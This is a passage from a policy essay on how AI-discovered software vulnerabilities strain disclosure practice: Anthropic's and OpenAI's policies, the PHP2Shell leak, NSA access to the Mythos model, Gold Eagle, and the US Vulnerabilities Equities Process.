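A match proves that the document existed when the fingerprint appeared, but the listed date is weaker evidence because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the fingerprint. An outsider who wants to prove when Anthropic held a finding needs a saved copy of the ledger from that day. The ledger's 7,349 entries cover only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so most candidates are not in it. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the fingerprint stays but the public may never see the document. The ledger is good protection against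 a company later exaggerating what it knew, but it doesn't prevent the company from leaving out a flaw it wants to hide.

In June, three weeks after the dashboard launched, Garrity complained that it had not changed since. It listed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic's announcement had mentioned 88 published advisories. It also omitted the only numbered vulnerability in Anthropic's original Mythos announcement, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic has largely fixed these problems. The November snapshot, the dashboard's fortieth revision, includes the FreeBSD flaw and counts 733 official identifiers. The dashboard still rates severity on four levels without publishing the underlying standard scores, which Garrity had wanted.

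Garrity also found the policy contradictory, because Anthropic promised both to share details once a patch was out and to wait 45 days after a patch. The promises are consistent if the first means a short notice and the second the full technical account, though the policy could make this clearer. Under the new periods, if a vendor patches a serious flaw on day 25, the full account would not appear until day 55. If the vendor does nothing, details could be published on day 30, which seems a reasonable incentive to patch.

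The most serious complaint was about missed deadlines. By June, ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. This criticism still holds, because Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had not disclosed some high- and critical-severity flaws that were past the limit, though it did not say how many. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports under the policy that starts in January.

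### Flaws held by partners and by OpenAI

Anthropic's dashboard covers flaws in open-source software that the company's programme found. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview keep their own lists, mostly of flaws in commercial products and internal systems. Nobody publishes a combined count.

Until May 2026 these partners had to keep their findings inside Project Glasswing. They can now share findings, tools and code outside it if they follow responsible disclosure practices, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. Anthropic said that partners had originally asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, had argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Financial regulators had also pressed privately for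 the change, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

The new terms allow partners to share their findings but do not require it. A bank that finds a flaw in software that fifty other banks also use can now warn them, or it can protect itself without telling them.

OpenAI's rules give vendors more control than Anthropic's do. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every flaw found by an automated system, and the company then reports it privately. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent and does not commit to strict timelines. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor does not respond or act, or if it thinks publication is essential to protect itself or others. It may also inform US or foreign government bodies that handle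 vulnerability reports, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

Before or during this process, OpenAI's disclosure team checks whether the company uses the affected product and, if so, brings in the relevant internal teams. This is sensible, but it means OpenAI can protect its own systems while the product's other users wait for a patch. The policy does not require OpenAI to publish any counts, so outsiders cannot make the calculations for OpenAI that they can make for Anthropic from its dashboard.

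### PHP2Shell

Two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, show what can happen when news of a flaw spreads before the fix is released. About 70 percent of websites run PHP. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first signs of one flaw to 2024, when a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory after reaching its memory limit. Nobody could find a way to exploit this, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on a fix. Every option risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The foundation, which pays several of PHP's developers, now calls the delay a structural failure.

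In July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On August 11 it reported an attack that let someone run code on a PHP server without logging in. Nobody had found a working attack in the previous two years. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on August 24.

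Many more people had to know about the vulnerabilities before the public did. The PHP project publishes source code, and most users get their copy from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the developers gave distributors the patch in advance, and that cloud hosts and firewall companies received early warning so they could protect sites from the first day. The release was planned for October 22.

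Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on October 17, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The flaws' identifiers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on October 20. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, which people kept sharing after the firm deleted it. Early on October 21, the distributor Chainguard released patched software more than six hours before anyone else, so an attacker could study the fix while most users could not get it. PHP brought its own release forward by a day, to 13:40 UTC on October 21, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

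Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of working exploits justified acting before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, and the PHP Foundation found no working exploit among those circulating that evening. Amazon's record suggests that someone was already trying to exploit the vulnerability, though Amazon did not know whether the attempts would have worked on real systems.

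The public leak cannot explain the October 17 attempt, which came three days earlier. Either someone who knew about the flaws had already told others, or an attacker had found one independently. Syed and Khan (2026) point out in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that there is no evidence that the attacker used AI.

The recorded harm was smaller than many had feared. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By October 30, a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted", according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. But the security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, and at least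 758,000 internet addresses were running versions too old for PHP's own updates. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete PHP2Shell fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

The fix took 71 days from the first report, with several developers working full time. Anthropic's upcoming 30-day period would have ended on September 10, or on September 24 with the standard extension, and even the later date was about four weeks before a patch existed. Anthropic could have made an exception. Still, a deadline short enough to expire before someone else finds the flaw may be too short for repairing the most important software.

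PHP2Shell also involved only two flaws. Suppose each of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix has a one in a thousand chance of leaking within a year. If none were patched and the leaks were independent, about four or five would leak, with a nearly 99 percent chance of at least one leak. Most would affect far fewer people than a PHP flaw, and fewer people would know about each one beforehand. But a company with thousands of pending reports has to expect some leaks, even if it handles each flaw carefully.

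### A company's decision and the VEP's

Suppose the document company lets Anthropic search its program, and Claude finds the flaw before the NSA does. The decision about what to do next would be quite different from one made under the VEP.

| | VEP | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Disclose, unless the government has an overriding interest | Disclose | Report privately, publish with consent |
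| Who decides | Representatives of ten departments and agencies | Company staff, with outside firms checking many findings | Company staff |
| Time limit for telling the vendor | Seven business days after a decision to disclose, when possible | As soon as possible | No fixed period |
| Appeal | Any agency with a stake | None, though a maintainer can ask for more time | None |
| Public reporting | A yearly count of disclosures, published for one year so far | Counts for each stage and a ledger of findings | No count required |
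| In-house offensive user | Yes | No | No |

The last row explains much of the rest. Neither company gathers foreign intelligence, so V, the value of using the flaw, is close to zero. The expected harm from rediscovery or theft is therefore almost always enough reason to disclose. The company still has to decide which flaws to report first and how many a maintainer can handle, but it does not need a board to balance spying against defence.

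The lack of opposing interests also removes some protection. In the VEP, Homeland Security can argue for the hospital in Ohio and contest the decision if it loses. Nobody has that job at an AI company. If Anthropic leaves the document program's flaw in its backlog for six months, the hospital cannot appeal, because it does not know the flaw exists. Someone who thinks the company is too slow in general can complain publicly, as Garrity did, and Anthropic improved its ledger afterwards.

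Anthropic is well ahead of the US government on public reporting. Its dashboard tracks patches, which the intelligence agencies told Congress they do not count, and shows roughly how many flaws remain undisclosed. But Anthropic could stop publishing at any time, whereas the law requires the government's report, though the government has been slow to release it.

OpenAI also reserves the right to deviate from its policy, and Anthropic can delay publication when it sees a "compelling security-related reason", but doesn't specify whose security counts. Neither policy rules out keeping a flaw secret at an intelligence agency's request.

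## Government access to AI companies' models and findings

An intelligence agency could ask an AI company for the flaws its models have found, or run the models itself and keep what it finds. According to several accounts, most of them from anonymous sources, the NSA has been using one of Anthropic's models since at least April 2026.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that the NSA was using the model, according to two unnamed sources. One said that its use was spreading through the Defense Department. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not reply. The report was awkward for the Pentagon, which had moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder's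 *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the New York Times later reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved an arrangement for the NSA.

*NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft software. Officials said that the agency was comparing the model with its other tools and liked its speed. They did not say which flaws it had found or whether the agency already knew about them. The NSA almost certainly runs Microsoft software, as do many of the ministries it spies on, so the testing alone does not show whether the agency wants to repair flaws or exploit them.

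The best evidence of an interest in attack is another New York Times report, relayed in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, both to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This does not establish that the agency has used the model in an operation.

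Officials have confirmed little on the record beyond the Pentagon's use of Mythos to patch government systems. In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference panel in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He did not name any models or companies, or say whether a developer had let the agency use an unreleased system. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's servers, running a copy in a government environment, or receiving a model for security tests.

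If the NSA uses a model on a company's servers, the company may be able to see what the agency is searching and can cut off its access. The company may be unable to do either if the agency runs a copy on its own classified network. The New York Times reported that intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but that Mythos could run on older chips. This supposedly made Mythos the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks. If so, the agency may have or get a copy of the weights on its own computers, but no official has confirmed this.

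The NSA's access to Mythos 5 proved fragile in June. On June 12 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two unnamed people who said that parts of the agency then lost Mythos 5, though one thought the agency might still be able to use older versions. A US official gave The Economist's defence editor a similar account, saying that the agency's red teams, who attack its own networks to test them, had lost the model because their permission came through Project Glasswing.

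The export dispute interrupted the NSA's use of a model that might supply new exploits, though it could not have removed the exploits the agency had already stockpiled. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

The same official disputed Senator Mark Warner's much-repeated claim that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The official said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised red-team test. The test is therefore poor evidence of how Mythos would do against a foreign network whose defenders were trying to keep it out.

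### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the NSA, the Treasury and CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

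An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Thirty days is still enough time to do a lot of searching for vulnerabilities, and it comes before the release to partners, which may be long before a public release.

Critics doubt that the arrangement is fully voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that a company can decline to share a model but can't contest the NSA's label or see the test behind it. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar interviewed by Tews (2026) in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, expected that praising companies that take part, or criticizing those that don't, could pressure more of them to join. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration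 has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but doesn't name the models or a source. The claim is hard to reconcile with the order's ban on mandatory approval, unless the companies gave in without being legally required to.

The public may learn less about what the models can do. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cites reports that the government told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its results. Defensive agencies have not always had the same access to models as the NSA. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview in late April but CISA did not. CISA has reportedly used the model since.

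The order does not mention the VEP or specify what the government may do with flaws it finds during early access. It subjects that access to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". Developers presumably want these requirements in order to protect their models, but a broadly written agreement could also apply to the flaws.

### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which became Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle is meant to keep organisations from needlessly scanning the same code, check the flaws they report, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. Its reporting platform, VINCE, is a project with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according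 to CPO Magazine. When the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle in July, it said the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking reports.

The sceptical experts in Geller's report still expected Gold Eagle to help rank patches, which would be useful to a hospital facing hundreds of updates. But better ranking does not give PHP's volunteers more time to write patches, and Frazier notes that CISA, which is supposed to do much of the government's share of the work, has lost staff.

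Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) lists basic questions the announcement left open, including how companies join, what rules govern sharing, and how the government will protect sensitive reports. Protection matters because a database of unpatched flaws from many industries would be as useful to a thief as an exploit stockpile. The order also gave the NSA a consulting role in forming the clearinghouse, and neither the order nor the announcement bars the agency from using a report for espionage before a patch is out. A company would want that settled before reporting a flaw in someone else's product.

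### Which findings reach the Equities Review Board

Whether a flaw enters the VEP depends mainly on what the government and the vendor know. It makes no difference whether a person or a model found it.

| How the government comes to the flaw | Position under the charter |
|---|---|
| An NSA analyst finds it with a company's model | Enters review unless an exception or exclusion applies |
| A contractor finds it | Enters review if the contractor tells the agency; otherwise unclear |
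| A company tells an agency about it | Probably enters if the vendor does not know; stays out if the vendor knows |
| An agreement forbids the agency to pass it on | May be excepted; the details are classified |

Suppose an NSA analyst runs Mythos on the document program and finds its flaw. The company that makes the program does not know about the flaw, so the agency must submit it for review. The agency could avoid a board decision by claiming the exception for sensitive operations, or by reporting the flaw quickly if a red team found it during security research. If the model has only produced a suspected flaw, the charter is less helpful because it sets no deadline for checking whether the flaw is real.

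If a contractor gives the NSA a flaw, the agency is in the same position as if its own analyst had found it. But the contractor might keep the flaw and sell only the result. If a firm uses a model to break into the ministry and delivers the documents without explaining how it got in, the NSA may have no description of a flaw to submit. One could argue that a firm working on the government's orders finds flaws on the government's behalf, so what the firm knows should count as known to the government. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process charter does not clearly settle this, and an agency that wanted to avoid review would have a reason not to ask the firm how it got in.

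Whether a flaw enters review also depends on the order in which the company reports it. If Anthropic finds the flaw and tells CISA before it tells the document company, the government knows of a zero-day and the flaw should enter review, although a lawyer might argue that being told of a flaw is different from discovering it. If Anthropic tells the document company on the same day, the flaw counts as publicly known and does not enter review. A Windows flaw that Microsoft reports to the NSA is also excluded, because the vendor already knows about it.

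Nothing in the charter then stops the NSA from using the flaw until users install a patch, and PHP's developers took 71 days to produce theirs. Telling the vendor promptly is still better because it starts the repair, but it also means Homeland Security can't argue before the board that the government shouldn't use the flaw in the meantime.

The charter's exception for partner agreements may keep a flaw out of review if an agreement forbids disclosing it further. Because the exception's details are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a contract with an AI company qualifies.

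Project Glasswing shows how this might happen. Until May 2026, its partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, and one of Axios' sources said the NSA was among the unnamed organisations with access. If the NSA had accepted the same terms, it could have argued that a partner agreement covered the flaws it found in April. That argument is weaker for flaws found after Anthropic loosened the terms.

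### The request to pause cryptography research

Companies' findings have already led to a dispute that the VEP was not designed to settle. A software company can patch a missing check in its program, but a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption may affect thousands of products at once, and fixing it means moving them all to a different method, which can take years.

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that protects encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. The New York Times reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. Reuters then reported that Google had paused too, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions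 on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the story's two unnamed sources said that Anthropic had been on hold since October.

The same sources said the NSA was considering further measures. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit what customers could do with their models, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest US limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

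In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and have consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, and they do not mention a pause. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also hurrying to move their own systems to the newer, quantum-resistant standards, which do not share the weaknesses, and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

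The statement cites an objection by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

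There is a reasonable case for keeping the methods secret. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and nobody can replace the affected encryption quickly. Under the rule for keeping a flaw, the harm avoided by waiting (S) could be large if systems move to the newer standards in the meantime. A public warning without the details encourages that move while giving attackers less to work with. The NSA issued such a warning on December 2, which VandeHei says was sooner than the companies expected. The early warning suggests that the agency did not only want to keep the weaknesses for itself.

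The case for stopping the research is weaker. A pause leaves less to steal, but it does not slow a foreign laboratory. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so others can probably do similar work, although the companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said nearly two months had been lost to the pause at Anthropic, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A pause also makes it harder for defenders to learn which systems they need to replace first.

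The VEP offers no clear way to resolve this. It can govern what agencies do with a flaw they learn about from a company, but it gives the ERB no power over the company's own research or publications. It is also unclear who counts as the vendor of a mathematical method that anyone can use. Neither the joint statement nor VandeHei mentions the ERB. Under a first-look rule, the agency with the most to gain from broken encryption might learn of a weakness before the people who maintain the affected software, with no published procedure for deciding how long those maintainers should wait.

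### China's two-day rule

Chinese law already gives the government early access to information about software flaws. Since September 1, 2021, the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* have required vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the vendor.

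The ministry also expected early notice from others. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software, and reported it to the software's maintainers, as good practice requires. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry.

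It is harder to establish whether the state uses these reports for attacks. In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso (2023) found that the ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency centre, whose partners include part of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Chinese intelligence therefore appears to have a way to get the reports. Microsoft, in its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, judged that a rise in zero-day attacks by groups based in China probably reflected the rule's first full year. Neither source publicly traces a particular flaw from a vendor's report to an attack, and China was investing in hackers anyway, so its use of zero-days might have risen even without the rule.

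There is no sign that China restricted public disclosure when Mythos Preview arrived. Mosk found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after April 2026. However, this increase is weak evidence of how the state used the flaws before they became public.

The biggest difference between the American and Chinese systems is that US companies mostly choose what to share with the government, while China requires every vendor its rule covers to report flaws. A process like the VEP would not cover the flaws China collects this way, because the vendors already know about them. A Chinese vendor that uses a model to find 500 flaws in its own products has two days to report them all to the ministry, and will probably need much longer to fix them.

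## What happens to the equities process when a model supplies the vulnerabilities

The VEP dates from a time when a good exploit took skilled people weeks or months to produce, and its board still meets monthly to consider flaws one at a time. An agency with a frontier model could bring the board far more flaws than it is used to. The agency could also wait to look for a flaw until the day it wanted to use one, leaving the board nothing to review beforehand.

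### Thirty-nine flaws and five thousand

The US government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP in fiscal 2023. Anthropic reported 5,087 to software maintainers in about a year, roughly 130 times as many. The government's figure leaves out every flaw that agencies submitted and the board chose not to disclose. Anthropic's figure includes reports that no outside firm had checked, some of which are surely wrong. Anthropic's reports also don't add to the board's work, because the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. The comparison is only a rough guide to what an agency might find if it ran a similar model at a similar scale.

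The number of reports is still growing. Around the start of September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 2,300 reports and 421 known patches, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. Over the next two months, the number of reports more than doubled to 5,087, while the number of patches rose by only half. In April alone, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica investigation republished on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page. An August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the security firm Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days with its own AI system while responding to a single incident.

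If agencies submitted 4,000 flaws a year, the board would have about 333 to consider at each monthly meeting. In an eight-hour meeting, it could spend less than a minute and a half on each. The experts who prepare the decisions would see 16 new flaws every working day. With five business days to respond, each agency would have about 80 open at any time. At that volume, it would be much harder to dismiss Aitel and Tait's complaint that hundreds of flaws a year would need thousands of experts, which looked exaggerated when the board seemed to handle dozens.

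But the board does not have to discuss every flaw. When the agencies agree, it approves their recommendation. If they agreed on 90 percent of the 4,000, about 33 disputes would remain for each meeting, which would leave about 14 minutes for each one. Flaws found in security research can also go straight to the vendor without a board decision. An NSA team could run a model on the open-source software that American hospitals use and report nearly everything it found without going through the board.

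Retained flaws are harder to clear because the board reviews them again every year. If it kept a tenth of the 4,000, it would add 400 flaws a year to that review. After five years it could have 2,000 to reconsider annually, or about 167 a meeting, minus any that it had released or that had become public.

Falling behind would also keep more flaws secret, because a flaw stays secret while it waits for the board's decision. In May 2026, the main US vulnerability database moved 29,000 backlogged entries into a category called "Not Scheduled", according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). If the ERB did the same with its backlog, it would retain those flaws without anyone having decided to.

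Sending the flaws to vendors moves much of the queue to them. A Microsoft manager told colleagues in May that engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up with Mythos, ProPublica reported. *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* (Miller, 2026) reports that Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said in August that the backlog of flaws needing repair was larger than ever. Large vendors can still fix many flaws. Microsoft's September update fixed about 972, a record, according to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* page. PHP's volunteers could not fix that many, so an agency that disclosed flaws in bulk would have to send small projects their reports more slowly, or send patches with them.

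### Two months for a disputed flaw

The charter's time limits for a disputed flaw add up to about two months, and other people may find the flaw sooner. According to BestHub's *Why the 90‑Day Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Is Effectively Dead*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a bug that let customers get $5,000 items for free, and learned that ten others had already reported it. All eleven reports came within six weeks. This is one anecdote about a payment page, which is easier to test than an operating system. But Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, also expects many more disclosures that involve several parties, because people with AI tools are auditing the same foundational code.

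The expected loss from a two-month delay depends on the yearly chance that someone else finds the flaw. If that chance is 13 percent, as RAND's average lifetime implies, the chance over two months is about 2 percent. If it is 44 percent, the figure for a tenfold speed-up, the two-month chance is about 9 percent. With $100 million of potential harm, as in the invented case of the ministry, the expected loss rises from about $2 million to $9 million. That increase is a good reason to hurry, though the expected loss from keeping the flaw for a full year is far larger.

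The process can also move faster than its deadlines require. The board can meet early, agreement among the agencies shortens the timetable, and the charter does not stop agencies from protecting their own networks immediately. The government has also acted quickly outside the VEP on urgent flaws. In May, for example, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch a zero-day in Ivanti software.

*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. People who think the VEP is too slow may cite the three-hour figure, but it measures time after disclosure, when the board has already made its decision. It also cannot be typical of all flaws, since Google saw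 attacks on only 0.23 percent of those disclosed in 2026.

If anything, the figure supports the case for secrecy, because attackers now learn from patches faster. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework designed to turn security patches into exploits. But delaying disclosure reduces this harm only if users will install the patch faster later.

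The speed of AI exploit development causes a different problem for the board's options between disclosure and retention. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the patch was public, starting from only a rough idea of the flaw. If the board issued protective advice about the document program without revealing the flaw, it might advise users to switch off the feature that imports scanned files. Anyone with a good model would now know from that advice where to search. The board could still send such warnings, but it should probably give the vendor the full details at the same time, since the flaw may not stay secret for long.

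### A model that nobody has run

An agency must submit a flaw once it has discovered one. If the NSA has access to Mythos but hasn't run it on the document program, it knows of no flaw there and has nothing to submit. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model in April. An agency could follow the charter exactly and still have the means to break into hundreds of products, with no entry in the VEP's records.

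The NSA could decide on Monday that it wants the ministry's files, get an exploit from the model by Tuesday, copy the files on Wednesday, and submit the flaw for review on Thursday with a recommendation to disclose it. The charter doesn't forbid an agency from using a flaw before or during the review. If everyone then agreed to tell the vendor, the annual figures would count the flaw as promptly disclosed, even though the NSA had already used it.

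Finding flaws on demand is safer for the public than stockpiling them, so it is not obvious that anyone should object to it. The hospital in Ohio gets its patch, and the government has kept the flaw secret for days instead of years. The VEP's job is to decide whether a vendor learns of a flaw, not to approve operations. Agencies could also find flaws on demand before AI, because they had skilled hackers who could be assigned to programs they had not yet looked at, and nobody thought the board should review the hackers.

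An agency could use a model to get the benefits of a stockpile without calling it one. The model's raw output is a list of suspected flaws, and the charter defines a zero-day as exploitable. The agency could collect thousands of unchecked crashes in products its targets use, and confirm that one was exploitable only when it needed an exploit. It would arguably have nothing to submit until then, but someone who stole the list could check it with their own model in a few days.

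The decision not to search also matters more when searching is cheap. If a few thousand dollars would turn up the serious flaws in a program that most hospitals run, choosing not to look leaves the hospitals with flaws that could have been fixed. The charter covers only flaws the government has found, so an agency that expects to have to disclose a flaw has some reason to delay the search or avoid that program altogether.

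Agencies will still stockpile exploits for targets such as well-defended phones rather than rely on finding them on demand, because they will not want to start looking on the day of a crisis. The flaws they most want to keep will therefore still come before the board, at least in principle.

### A year between reviews

The board reconsiders each retained flaw once a year, so if the yearly chance of rediscovery is 5.7 percent, it accepts that much risk between reviews. If AI tripled the rate of rediscovery, the board would have to review each flaw every four months to keep the risk at that level. If AI increased the rate tenfold, the board would have to review each flaw about every five weeks.

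More frequent reviews would add to the board's workload. If it reviewed 400 retained flaws ten times a year, it would have to conduct 4,000 reviews. Fixed review dates are also a poor fit for a risk that jumps when a new model comes out. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers judged the open-weight Kimi K3 well below the best models at cyber tasks but better than GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model. Kimi K3 may be able to find flaws that GLM-5.2 could not, and the board ought to check for this in the week of the release.

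Under the charter's list of questions, U.S. officials are to consider "both current and near-term future conditions", so they could already assume that a rival will have a better model within the year. An emergency review could come sooner than the annual one, but only if someone catches an attacker using the flaw. As of its testimony for a House hearing in June, Google (2026) had confirmed only one case in which an attacker developed a zero-day exploit with AI. The attackers were criminals, and Google had to infer what states were doing.

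### If a flaw can be replaced at will

When an agency can easily replace a flaw, it loses less by disclosing it, so the board should disclose more. This is clearest with spare exploits. In the invented case, the NSA's first way into the ministry is worth $10 million a year. The expected harm of keeping it is $7.7 million, with $5.7 million from rediscovery (a 5.7 percent chance of $100 million) and $2 million from a leak (a 1 percent chance of $200 million). Suppose the model finds a second flaw that gives the same access. The agency needs the spare only if it loses the first flaw to rediscovery or a leak. The chance of that is less than 7 percent a year, so the spare is worth under $700,000. Keeping it adds $5.7 million of expected harm from rediscovery alone. The board should therefore keep one flaw and disclose the other, unless the program has so many flaws that fixing one hardly protects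 the hospital.

Disclosure may also sacrifice less access than it seems to. If the ministry takes the average 243 days to install the patch, the NSA can keep using the flaw for eight months after telling the vendor and loses only a third of the first year's access. A careful target will patch sooner, and the patch may help it discover past intrusions, as Aitel and Tait warned. But models have also made it cheaper to attack unpatched machines. Healey cites a test in which Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from known vulnerabilities for well under $20,000. Annex B already lists other ways to get the same result as a consideration, and these are now available more often.

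If models let an agency develop exploits quickly, it could easily end up with a larger stockpile unless a board insists on counting the public's losses. The NSA gets the intelligence, while hospitals and companies bear most of the harm when someone else finds the same vulnerability. When an exploit took months to develop, an agency had its own reasons to be careful with it, because a leak could waste that work. An agency that can make a replacement in a week loses little from a leak, and a hundred spares cost almost nothing to keep.

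Agencies might also retain more flaws if they expected a shortage. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, raises the possibility that faster discovery will leave governments with fewer usable flaws, since defenders can find and fix them too. But saving flaws for later would work poorly for software that defenders are searching. With a 44 percent yearly chance of rediscovery, only about one flaw in ten would still be secret after four years. Those would probably be the flaws that are hardest for models to find, and an agency will argue hardest to keep them.

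So the replacement argument supports disclosing nearly all the flaws in products where the model keeps finding more. It gives little reason to disclose a rare flaw in a well-defended system, and an agency has a strong incentive to describe the flaws it holds as rare. The board could check that claim by asking how long the model took to find the flaw and how many similar ones it found on the way.

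### Calls for change

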